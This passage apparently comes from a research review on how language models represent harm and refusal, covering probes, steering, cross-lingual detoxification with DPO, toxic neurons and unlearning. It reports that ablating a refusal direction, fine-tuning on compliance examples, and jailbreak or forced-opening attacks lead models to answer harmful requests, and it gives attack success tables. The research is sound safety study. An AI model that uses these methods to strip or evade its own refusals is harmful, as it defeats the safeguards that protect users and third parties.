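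AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If a new dataset raised all four scores by 10, AUROC would still be 0.75, but a probe with its threshold at 5.5 would label every prompt harmful. A classifier with a high AUROC can also miss many harmful prompts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts, it caught only 30 percent of harmful ones.

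A probe shows that a model's activations carry a property, but not that the property affects what the model writes. To test for that effect, researchers use steering. While the model processes a prompt, they replace the activation a with a + c·d, where d is the direction being tested and c sets the strength of the push, and let the model continue. If pushing the activations for harmless requests along a harmfulness direction makes the model refuse them, the direction can influence refusals. But the push may be larger than any that occurs in normal use, so steering doesn't show how much the model ordinarily relies on the direction.

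### Seven kinds of harm across the training of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints, copies of its weights saved at intervals during training. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory forum report from June 2026, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints, from the randomly initialized network through pretraining, SFT and DPO to the finished chat model.

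They studied seven categories of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they took 1,000 training prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests, and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint, they computed one direction per category as the difference between the mean layer 15 activations on the harmful and harmless prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from all seven categories together, and tested every direction on about 150 further prompts per category.

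AUROC was already near its maximum at the start of training, when the weights were random and the model could not have learned anything about harm. A random network still assigns each word a fixed vector and mixes those vectors across the prompt. If harmful prompts use certain words more often, their mean activation will differ from that of harmless prompts, and the direction will reflect the difference in vocabulary.

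To test this, Pace and colleagues had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. In some categories, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, which is still above the 0.5 expected of an untrained network. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed close to 1 even at initialization, so some cue had survived the rewording.

They then used harmless prompts that copy the sentence structure of harmful ones. The random network scored near chance on these, and AUROC rose more steadily during training. When they paraphrased these harmless prompts to remove the shared structure, the high early scores returned. The cues therefore included sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

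Two controls support the same conclusion. Scores for a truthfulness direction, computed from a different dataset, rose during pretraining instead of starting near the ceiling, so the early scores for harm probably come from the harm datasets. When Pace and colleagues shuffled the harmful and harmless labels at random, the average AUROC over 20 runs was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At later checkpoints, though, single runs could score far above or below that, because the activations had become so structured that a small imbalance in the shuffled labels could shift the score.

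Vocabulary does not explain everything, however. From SFT onward, AUROC was high on the rewritten prompts too. Pace and colleagues also steered the finished chat model along directions from six checkpoints and counted refusals on a mixture of harmful and harmless questions, of which it normally refused about 31 percent. The earliest directions mostly produced incoherent text. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward changed the refusal rate predictably, and those from after SFT had a much stronger effect. Some usable representation of harm therefore seems to exist before any safety training.

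Pushing towards harm could bring the refusal rate close to 100 percent, but pushing away from it reduced the rate only modestly. Pace and colleagues conclude that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal.

The seven categories share a general component, but they don't merge into one direction at any checkpoint. Violence and non-violent crime stay close to the general harm direction, and financial crime and drug abuse are often close to it too. Discrimination is further away, and hate speech and especially privacy violation are further still. Most of this arrangement forms in the first few thousand training steps, although privacy and hate speech move somewhat closer to general harm at SFT.

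Some of the shared component may be an artefact, because all seven directions are computed by subtracting a mean over prompts drawn from the same harmless dataset. Anything that distinguishes BeaverTails from Alpaca, such as a blunter style, therefore shows up in all of them. Pace and colleagues saw part of the same grouping in the random network and attribute it to shared wording or structure in the data.

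The directions for all categories changed together, in phases that roughly match the stages of training. The largest single shift after pretraining came at SFT. DPO, the stage that penalizes rejected answers, left the directions close to where SFT had put them, and they stayed close in the finished model. The shift at SFT does not show that SFT taught the model about harm. Pace and colleagues do not know how many training steps separate the pretrained and SFT checkpoints, and the mean activation of harmless prompts shifted at the same points in training as those of the harmful categories, which suggests a general reorganization.

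### Why probes fail on unfamiliar prompts

The harmless prompts that exposed the structural cue come from *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues. The researchers trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using the last layer's activations at each prompt's last token, in seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

The probes were about 99 percent accurate or better on test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts. When probes trained on one harmful dataset were tested on two others, AdvBench and HarmBench, their accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points, and the best probe caught only 43 percent of the harmful prompts. On Dolly, an unfamiliar harmless dataset, accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points, so most of the failures were harmful prompts that the probes labelled harmless.

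A much cruder classifier did nearly as well on familiar data. Naive Bayes, which uses only the frequency of words and short phrases in a prompt rather than a model's activations, scored between 84 and 100 percent, and usually above 95. Probes on the network's first layer, where little processing has happened, also scored 94 to 98 percent on familiar data.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent while keeping the same grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A classifier that responds to harm should label these prompts harmless. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. For the two kinds of rewrite, accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe labelled harmless.

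| Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites, same structure | Harmless rewrites, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three quarters of the innocent rewrites harmful, and most of these errors disappeared when GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, so the probes evidently relied on the phrasing of instructions. They also relied on single words, since they flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process.

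Llorente-Saguer found an even simpler cue in the final punctuation mark. The harmful prompts in AdvBench all end in a full stop, while the prompts in Alpaca usually do not. A classifier that checks only this mark separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99.

These failures show which cues are easiest for a probe to learn, but they do not show that the model lacks a concept of harm. A probe can separate AdvBench from Alpaca by phrasing alone, so training on them gives it no reason to use meaning. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the answers were right 96.5 to 100 percent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they asked about the original datasets, not the innocent rewrites, so the models could also have relied on alarming words.

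### Better controls recover a more general signal

Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from prompts, then fitted directions separating harmful from harmless prompts in 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each direction was fitted on only 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.96 when the harmful prompts came from HarmBench or JailbreakBench, neither of which was used to fit the directions. It rose to about 0.98 when the harmless prompts contained alarming words, where a direction that responded mainly to such words should have done badly. The result also held in one model family up to 9 billion parameters. One independent researcher wrote the preprint, which covers only plainly written English prompts.

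Llorente-Saguer's AUROC figures are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while Wang and colleagues' accuracy also depends on a threshold set on the training data. If an unfamiliar dataset lowers all the scores, a probe can rank the prompts correctly and still miss nearly every harmful one. This could explain some of the lopsided failures in *False Sense of Security*, but not all of them, because the innocent rewrites scored high for harmfulness when they should have scored low.

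In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) studied three larger open models. They left out one source of malicious prompts at a time and tested how well a direction from the remaining sources detected it. The ranking score (AUROC) was 0.96 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.74 for Gemma 4 12B, where the direction varied widely between sources. Some models of this size therefore have a general direction for malicious prompts, while in others it is much weaker. David and Fomin work at a company that sells AI security products, and they do not claim that their probes measure harmfulness itself.

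A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts well may not be the one the model uses. Llorente-Saguer computed two directions at the same layer, one by combining all the tokens of the prompt and one from the last token only. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Removing the last-token direction from the activations hardly affected detection from the combined tokens. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing "does not isolate a unique computational feature". Experiments that ablate one harmfulness direction may therefore leave another intact.

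### Harmfulness and refusal are different directions

Many researchers once treated a model's refusal of a request and its recognition of harm as the same thing. In 2024, a study of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. The study computed this direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, at the last token before the answer. Ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

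*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the earlier idea of a single refusal direction. It found a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because a request is beyond the model's abilities. The directions differ, and those for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the rest. But steering the model along any of them has nearly the same effect. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share, along with other features that shape the style of each kind.

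Zhao and colleagues asked whether the refusal direction also represents harm. In three open chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B), they compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole input, which ends with fixed markers that signal the start of the model's answer.

The model's mistakes were the informative cases because they separate harm from refusal. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly grouped with harmful requests it refused, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused mostly grouped with other harmless ones. At the end of the whole input, requests grouped by the model's response instead, so harmful requests that it answered were close to harmless requests that it answered. The activations thus tracked harm at the earlier token and refusal at the later one.

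From these two positions, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two are quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one can cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94 percent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100 percent. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models base refusals partly on the harm signal, but that this signal is not always enough to cause a refusal. This agrees with the uneven steering results in Olmo.

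The harmfulness direction and the refusal direction produce the same behaviour in ordinary conversation, but they have different effects when the model must answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

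The task is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. On a harmless request, "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. If the model still answers "No" after a push towards refusal, its judgement may be unchanged, or the push may favour that word. Zhao and colleagues confirmed in a forum discussion that the task's "refusal rate" is just the share of "No" answers. The harmfulness direction does not have this problem, because it moved answers away from the correct word on both harmless and harmful requests.

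The comparison is also uneven. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They applied the refusal direction to the whole input, because it had almost no effect when applied only to those tokens. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because some responded to the original request instead of answering it.

The harmfulness direction is less unified than the refusal direction. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the harmfulness direction for that same category from hateful and violent requests, the model called all the requests harmless. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect. The direction for political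 campaigning made the model call 32 percent of the requests harmless, and the average over all categories 52 percent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) divides harm much more finely, with a separate probe for each of 55 kinds, from racial hate to employment scams.

These results are consistent with the Olmo report's finding that harms share a component but remain distinct. If a penalty on one kind of harm worked through such directions, it would probably reach other kinds unevenly. Detection is also uneven. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal and tested it on a dataset of offensive and violent text that differed from its training prompts. The version based on Qwen2 caught between 20 and 51 percent of the text, depending on the category, and between 83 and 95 percent after they added about 50 examples of the relevant kind. The version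 based on Llama 2, whose harmfulness directions are more alike across categories, caught at least 79 percent without added examples.

### A readable concept need not be the one that training used

The better-controlled studies make it likely that many open models have a direction that responds to harm across several datasets, which is the representation that concept-level suppression needs. Most of these models have fewer than 13 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for larger ones.

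The toy model of shared features shows why safety training might not have used that direction. Every harmful prompt in it activates the concept feature at strength 1. A probe would detect the feature equally well whether training had lowered the concept's weight by 100 or changed only the weights on wording, because the probe doesn't measure the weight that connects the feature to the answer, and suppression depends on that weight.

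In real models, too, behaviour can change while the representation of harm hardly does. Llorente-Saguer found harmfulness directions that worked about equally well in pretrained models, in their chat versions and in versions with the refusal direction removed. AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between the last two, although the chat versions refuse harmful requests and the versions without the refusal direction largely do not. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal in their activations hardly changed. Since training can remove refusals while hardly changing the representation of harm, it could presumably also have added them that way.

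The probing and steering experiments described here mainly test for representations of harm in the prompt, while a penalty lowers the probability of a completion. The direction that marks a request for car-theft instructions as harmful may not activate on the instructions themselves, and a penalty on those instructions could work through a different representation of harm or through none.

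## Does an English-only penalty on toxic text reach other languages, and through what?

Researchers can study toxic text directly in a model's completions, whereas most probing experiments use harmful prompts. Toxic text includes insults, threats, profanity and sexually explicit language, and automated classifiers can score it in many languages. If developers penalize it only in English and the model then writes less of it in Korean, the penalty must have done more than suppress English words.

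In the formula for a model's last layer, the factor u · u′ is close to zero if the model predicts English tokens after one prompt and Korean tokens after the other. So any sizeable effect of an English-only penalty on Korean must come from earlier layers, which process both languages. Spanish and German are weaker tests because they share an alphabet and many word pieces with English.

### Training in English, testing in 17 languages

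Li and colleagues trained six open models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. They tested the models in 17 languages, including English, on about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw out toxic text. Some prompts were professional translations from English, and others were written by hand for one language.

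For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens, and a classifier scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, using a threshold of 0.5, averaged over the 17 languages.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
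| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

English cannot account for these averages. Even if mGPT never wrote toxic English after training, its average over the other 16 languages would be only 4.1 percent.

The larger models improved less, but this does not show that transfer weakens with size, because Li and colleagues trained all the weights of only the two smallest models. For the others, they trained a small add-on with less than 2 percent of the parameters. BLOOM 1.7B also stayed more toxic when they trained it with such an add-on than when they trained all its weights.

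The training made mGPT's text less predictable to a separate language model, a common measure of lost fluency, and narrowed the range of words the larger models used. Li and colleagues attribute part of the lost fluency to the prompts, about 40 percent of which contain toxic words that make a civil continuation less natural than a toxic one. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese hardly changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the drop in toxicity.

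### Does the result hold for newer models?

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the test with the same English pairs on four chat models of 8 or 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse. DPO reduced toxicity in all four, in English and in the other languages.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found more serious side effects than Li and colleagues' tests suggested. After DPO, Llama 3.1 more often continued a prompt in the wrong language. In one example, it continued a German prompt with non-toxic text in another language. The two Aya models kept to the right language but became less fluent. Switching languages does not explain the drop in toxicity, because Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the prompt's language, and including the others made little difference.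 They still recommend training in each language instead of relying on transfer from English.

Transfer across languages also occurs in preference tuning unrelated to toxicity. *CroCo* (2026) reports that DPO on a model's own answers improved results in most languages, even though the scoring model was trained only on English preferences. Transfer to Korean therefore shows that the model shares something between languages, but it doesn't show that the shared part is specific to harm.

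All the models in these toxicity experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to frontier systems, whose developers also train them on far more multilingual data.

### Which languages benefit most

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Swedish. Li and colleagues suspected that transfer depends on how closely the model's representations of a language match its representations of English. To measure the match, they used the model's activations to compute a vector for each of 200 toxic prompts in every language. They then checked how often the English vector closest to a Korean prompt's vector, for example, came from that prompt's translation.

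Toxicity tended to fall by a larger percentage in languages where this retrieval accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2 7B.

We would expect this if the penalty works through representations that languages share. But the languages that match English well also tend to be related to it and to have more pretraining data. Czech uses the Latin alphabet, yet it was among the four languages with the least pretraining data in mGPT and among those that improved least.

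Neplenbroek and colleagues compared several of these explanations. Similarity to English in grammar, geography or language family did not predict how much toxicity fell. Shared word pieces and similarity between sentence representations each predicted it to a low or moderate degree in Gemma 2 9B, but in none of the other chat models. In Aya Expanse, toxicity fell less in languages whose sentence representations were more similar to those of English. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in every model except the two Aya models.

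This is only a partial failure to replicate, because Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of sentence representations, not retrieval accuracy. Two languages can have a high average similarity even if individual sentences don't match their translations. The weak role of shared word pieces matters more here, because it makes it unlikely that the penalty spreads mainly through spelling that other languages share with English.

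### The neurons that promote toxic words

To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with thousands of neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which determines what it contributes. If x is the activation entering the block, the neuron's strength is m = f(k · x). The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative numbers into values near zero. The block adds up the contributions of all its neurons:

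MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Multiplying a value vector by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's strength is positive, it makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely.

Li and colleagues used only English text to find the neurons responsible for toxicity. They trained a probe to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments, then ranked all 196,608 value vectors in mGPT by their cosine similarity to the probe's direction. Of the top 100, they kept the 36 whose neurons had a positive average activation while the model continued toxic English prompts.

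These 36 neurons affected toxicity in every language tested. When Li and colleagues lowered their strength by a fixed amount, without any training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the strength of four of them made the model continue "I want to" with sexual content in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Before DPO, the neurons also responded to toxic prompts in many languages, and after it their average strength was lower in all 17.

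Li and colleagues call this "dual multilinguality", because the neurons' key vectors respond to prompts in several languages and their value vectors promote words in several languages. For example, one value vector promotes words for sex in English, Malay, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. They conclude that English DPO transfers because it suppresses these neurons.

The intervention shows that these neurons can control toxicity in every language, but not that DPO works through them. The researchers chose how far to lower the neurons' strength and could lower it further than DPO does. Measuring how much the neurons contribute to DPO's effect requires changing them exactly as much as DPO did and leaving everything else alone.

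### What did DPO change?

Li and colleagues took their training pairs and their method for finding toxic neurons from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). That study applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, an English model with 355 million parameters. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. The weights in each part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO, and the value vectors that promote toxic words were still there.

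Lee and colleagues explain the drop by saying the model bypasses the toxic neurons. Many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to an offset δ, so the activation entering a later block is x + δ instead of x. The strength of a toxic neuron with key vector k then depends on k · x + k · δ. If k · x is 2 and k · δ is −1.8, the input to f falls from 2 to 0.2 and the neuron contributes almost nothing, although its key and value vectors have not changed.

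To test the explanation, the researchers changed seven toxic neurons in the trained model, and the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. The model had therefore kept its ability to write toxic text after DPO. But the intervention could have restored toxicity without reversing the change that DPO made to reduce it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured the contribution of the toxic neurons with activation patching. This means copying the internal values of one model into another and seeing how the output changes. They proceeded as follows:

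1. They ran a pretrained model and its DPO version on the same 1,199 English prompts and recorded the average strength of every neuron over the next 20 tokens.
2. In the pretrained model, they set the strengths of the chosen neurons to their averages in the DPO version and left the other neurons to respond as usual.
3. They measured toxicity again and divided the fall by the fall that DPO itself had produced.

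For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the score by 0.255, from 0.496 to 0.241. Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe lowered it by only 0.008, to 0.488, so those neurons account for about 3 percent of the effect. The table gives the results for all four models.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
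| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Even in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, the toxic neurons explain only a quarter of the drop in toxicity. Yang and colleagues did not patch mGPT or test other languages, so it is still unmeasured how much of the cross-lingual effect passes through Li and colleagues' 36 neurons. The English results suggest the share could be small.

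### Four groups of neurons

Most of DPO's effect comes from small changes spread across the whole network. Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to toxicity as its strength times the alignment of its value vector with the toxicity probe's direction. The alignment is positive if the two point the same way and negative if they point opposite ways. The strength can also be positive or negative, so the neurons fall into four groups. The examples in the table are invented.

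| Alignment with the toxicity direction | Strength before DPO | Change in strength | Example of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Falls | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 becomes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Positive | Negative | Becomes more negative | 2 × −0.10 = −0.2 becomes 2 × −0.15 = −0.3 |
| Negative | Positive | Rises | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 becomes −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 |
| Negative | Negative | Moves towards zero | −2 × −0.10 = 0.2 becomes −2 × −0.05 = 0.1 |

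The contribution to toxicity falls in every row. The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues describe are in the top row. The neurons in the bottom two rows have value vectors that point away from toxicity, so DPO reduces toxicity partly by strengthening their anti-toxic effect.

In Llama 3.1, the four groups are almost equal in size and together contain 239,460 neurons. When Yang and colleagues patched all four, the toxicity score fell to 0.278, close to the 0.241 under DPO. Patching lowered the score more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, to 0.139 and 0.138.

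This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and colleagues put a neuron in one of the four groups only if its contribution to toxicity fell after DPO. Such neurons make up 52 to 58 percent of all neurons in each model, and the contributions of the rest rose. Patching only the neurons whose contributions fell lowers toxicity, and it can do so by more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose contributions rose. Patching also replaces each neuron's strength, which varies from token to token, with a single average, so it can't reproduce a change that DPO makes only in some contexts.

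A further experiment avoids these problems because it uses nothing from the DPO version. Yang and colleagues changed the strengths of 55 percent of the neurons in the pretrained model by 1 percent each, in the direction that lowers toxicity according to the table. In Llama 3.1, the toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same score as under DPO. This shows that a slight shift away from the toxicity direction, spread over many neurons, is enough to lower toxicity as much as DPO does. Like DPO, the edit had a drawback, since the edited model's text overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia text.

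### A concept of toxicity or a cluster of words?

These experiments rule out the narrowest version of surface-level suppression for toxic text, because toxicity fell in Korean and Arabic even though the training data contained neither. The consistent shift along one direction also fits the concept-level explanation better than separate changes to individual English words would.

It is less clear what the direction represents. When Yang and colleagues converted their probes into tokens, most of the tokens were swear words and other obscenities. They also repeated the 1 percent edit with a direction that required no probe. They averaged the model's vectors for five English swear words and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing 60 percent of the neurons along this direction reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, with scores of 0.258 in Llama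 3.1 and 0.162 in Mistral, compared with 0.241 and 0.191 under DPO.

The value vectors in mGPT point to a similar conclusion. Li and colleagues published the tokens that each of the 36 vectors promotes, with a theme where they could find one. Several promote words with related meanings, such as one that promotes words for murder, poison and violation in English, French, Russian and other languages. At least five promote sexual vocabulary, though one of these mostly promotes ordinary, non-toxic words for girls and women. At least 13 of the 36 have no toxic theme, including one that promotes single capital letters.

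The experiments therefore suggest that the penalty suppresses something between surface patterns and a general notion of harm. These neurons group words by meaning across scripts, so the effect is not tied to English spelling. But a cluster of toxic words in many languages is much narrower than a general notion of harm. Polite, accurate instructions for committing fraud contain few of these words, and a toxicity classifier would probably give them a low score. A penalty that works only through such clusters would make a model less abusive in 17 languages but would not change its answers about fraud.

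The way Lee and colleagues built the training pairs adds to the uncertainty. They generated the non-toxic continuations by having GPT-2 always choose the most likely next token, and the toxic ones by steering it towards text that a toxicity probe scores highly. The rejected, toxic continuations differ from the preferred ones along the probe's direction by design, so it is unsurprising that DPO moves the model away from that direction. The problem is worst for GPT-2, where the same probe guided the text and identified the toxic neurons. The other models had their own probes, although these were trained on the same labelled comments.

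DPO may also have taught the models to write in the style of a news report. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, mGPT continues a threatening prompt in both English and Spanish as if it were a quotation in a news report. Neplenbroek and colleagues saw this in their models too, which sometimes attributed the offensive words to an imagined suspect or victim. Chat models already did this in their least toxic continuations before training. This style would lower toxicity in any language in which the model can imitate news reports, even without a representation of toxicity. It can't be the whole explanation, because mGPT's Chinese continuation of the same prompt does not read like a news report. Comparing continuations of harmless prompts before and after DPO would show whether the models had adopted the style more generally.

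### Does imitation cross languages too?

The transfer across languages would be weak evidence about penalties if training on acceptable text alone reduced toxicity just as well. To test this, Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned the four chat models on only the preferred continuations from the DPO pairs, which removes the penalty and keeps everything else. Toxicity rose, both in the other languages and in the models' overall scores. It also rose after supervised fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic online comments.

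One possible reason is that these models had already had safety training, and fine-tuning a chat model to continue plain text may make it less cautious. SFT did better on a different task, reducing stereotypes. Training on 95,000 English sentences rewritten to counter stereotypes reduced stereotyping in other languages, and it worked better than DPO on a much smaller dataset of about 1,100 pairs.

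Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, tested imitation in more languages. They fine-tuned multilingual models on 300 neutral sentences in one language, each rewritten from a toxic sentence, and then asked the models to complete toxic sentences in seven languages. The table shows the drop in average toxicity, in points on a 100-point scale, from a starting level of 23 to 25. A negative number means toxicity rose.

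| Language of the fine-tuning text | Aya Expanse 8B | Aya 23 8B | mT5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10.4 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.6 |
| Arabic | 2.3 | 0.4 | 14.2 |
| Russian | 0.5 | −1.8 | 14.4 |
| English | −2.0 | −0.8 | 14.7 |
| Chinese | −8.2 | −9.9 | 14.6 |
| Hindi | −9.6 | −3.6 | 14.9 |

Imitation can therefore reduce toxicity in languages outside the training data, but in the Aya models the effect depends heavily on the training language. Training on English made both models slightly more toxic on average. The paper's text attributes a 2.34-point reduction to English, but its table lists that figure under Arabic. English training also raised Aya Expanse's toxicity on neutral sentences from about 10 to 21.

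mT5's toxicity fell by almost the same amount whichever language the model trained on. This looks like broad transfer, but a small amount of fine-tuning on any ordinary text may have changed how mT5 completes sentences. Beniwal and colleagues did not compare SFT with DPO, and 300 sentences is very little next to 24,576 pairs, so their results cannot show how much a penalty adds. Neplenbroek and colleagues' comparison isolates the penalty better, and only DPO reduced toxicity in it.

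### Why refusals may transfer less

Refusing malicious instructions seems to carry over between languages less well than avoiding toxic text. Li and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found limited transfer of refusals from English to languages with little training data, and one also found this for Chinese. A general notion of harm shared by all languages should help a model with both tasks.

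Part of the contrast may come from the choice of languages. The toxicity classifier covers only languages with at least a moderate amount of text online, so Li and colleagues could not test the languages in which refusals fail most often. They expect toxic text to remain a problem in those languages too. The choice of languages does not explain the result for Chinese, which was among the 17 languages in which DPO reduced toxicity.

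The tasks also require different things of a model. To write less toxic text, it only has to use a family of related words less often, and mGPT groups such words across languages. To refuse a harmful request in Chinese, a model has to recognize the harm and then refuse because of it. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, so a model could still recognize harm in Chinese but be less likely to refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues observed a similar pattern with tool use.

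The measurements may also exaggerate the difference. Average toxicity falls gradually, so it shows a partial effect, but the harmful-answer rate may hardly change until a refusal becomes more likely than the harmful answer. Measuring the probability of the harmful answer before and after English training would reveal a partial effect. Testing an English-trained harmfulness probe on Chinese requests that the model still answers would show whether the model represents those requests as harmful.

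## Does penalizing harmful answers reach further than imitating refusals?

In the toxicity experiments, DPO lowered toxicity in chat models where fine-tuning on clean text alone raised it. For harmful requests, the equivalent test is to train one copy of a model to imitate refusals and another on the same requests with a penalty on the harmful completions. In several studies similar to this, the penalized copy nearly always gives fewer harmful answers, especially under attack, but few of the studies changed only the penalty.

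### Training on 100 questions, testing on 100 others

Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 100 of HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests for training and kept the other 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an uncensored model wrote a harmful answer. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations, but no attack prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. Zhang and colleagues use the term "ripple effect" for the spread of unlearning to requests outside the training data.

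The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 unseen questions. Every column but the last gives the percentage of harmful answers. The manual attacks are ten human-written prompts, and the automated column averages results from three kinds of attack software. A forced opening makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

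| Training | Plain question | Manual attacks | Automated attacks | Forced opening | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 25 | 67.8 | 81 | 87 | 4.0 |
| SFT on refusals | 17 | 54.3 | 72 | 88 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 41 | 12 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 5 | 0 | 5.2 |
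| Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 7 | 0 | 29.6 |

The baseline in the first row is the original chat model after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the harmless conversations so that it would match the others. They note that this fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safety training.

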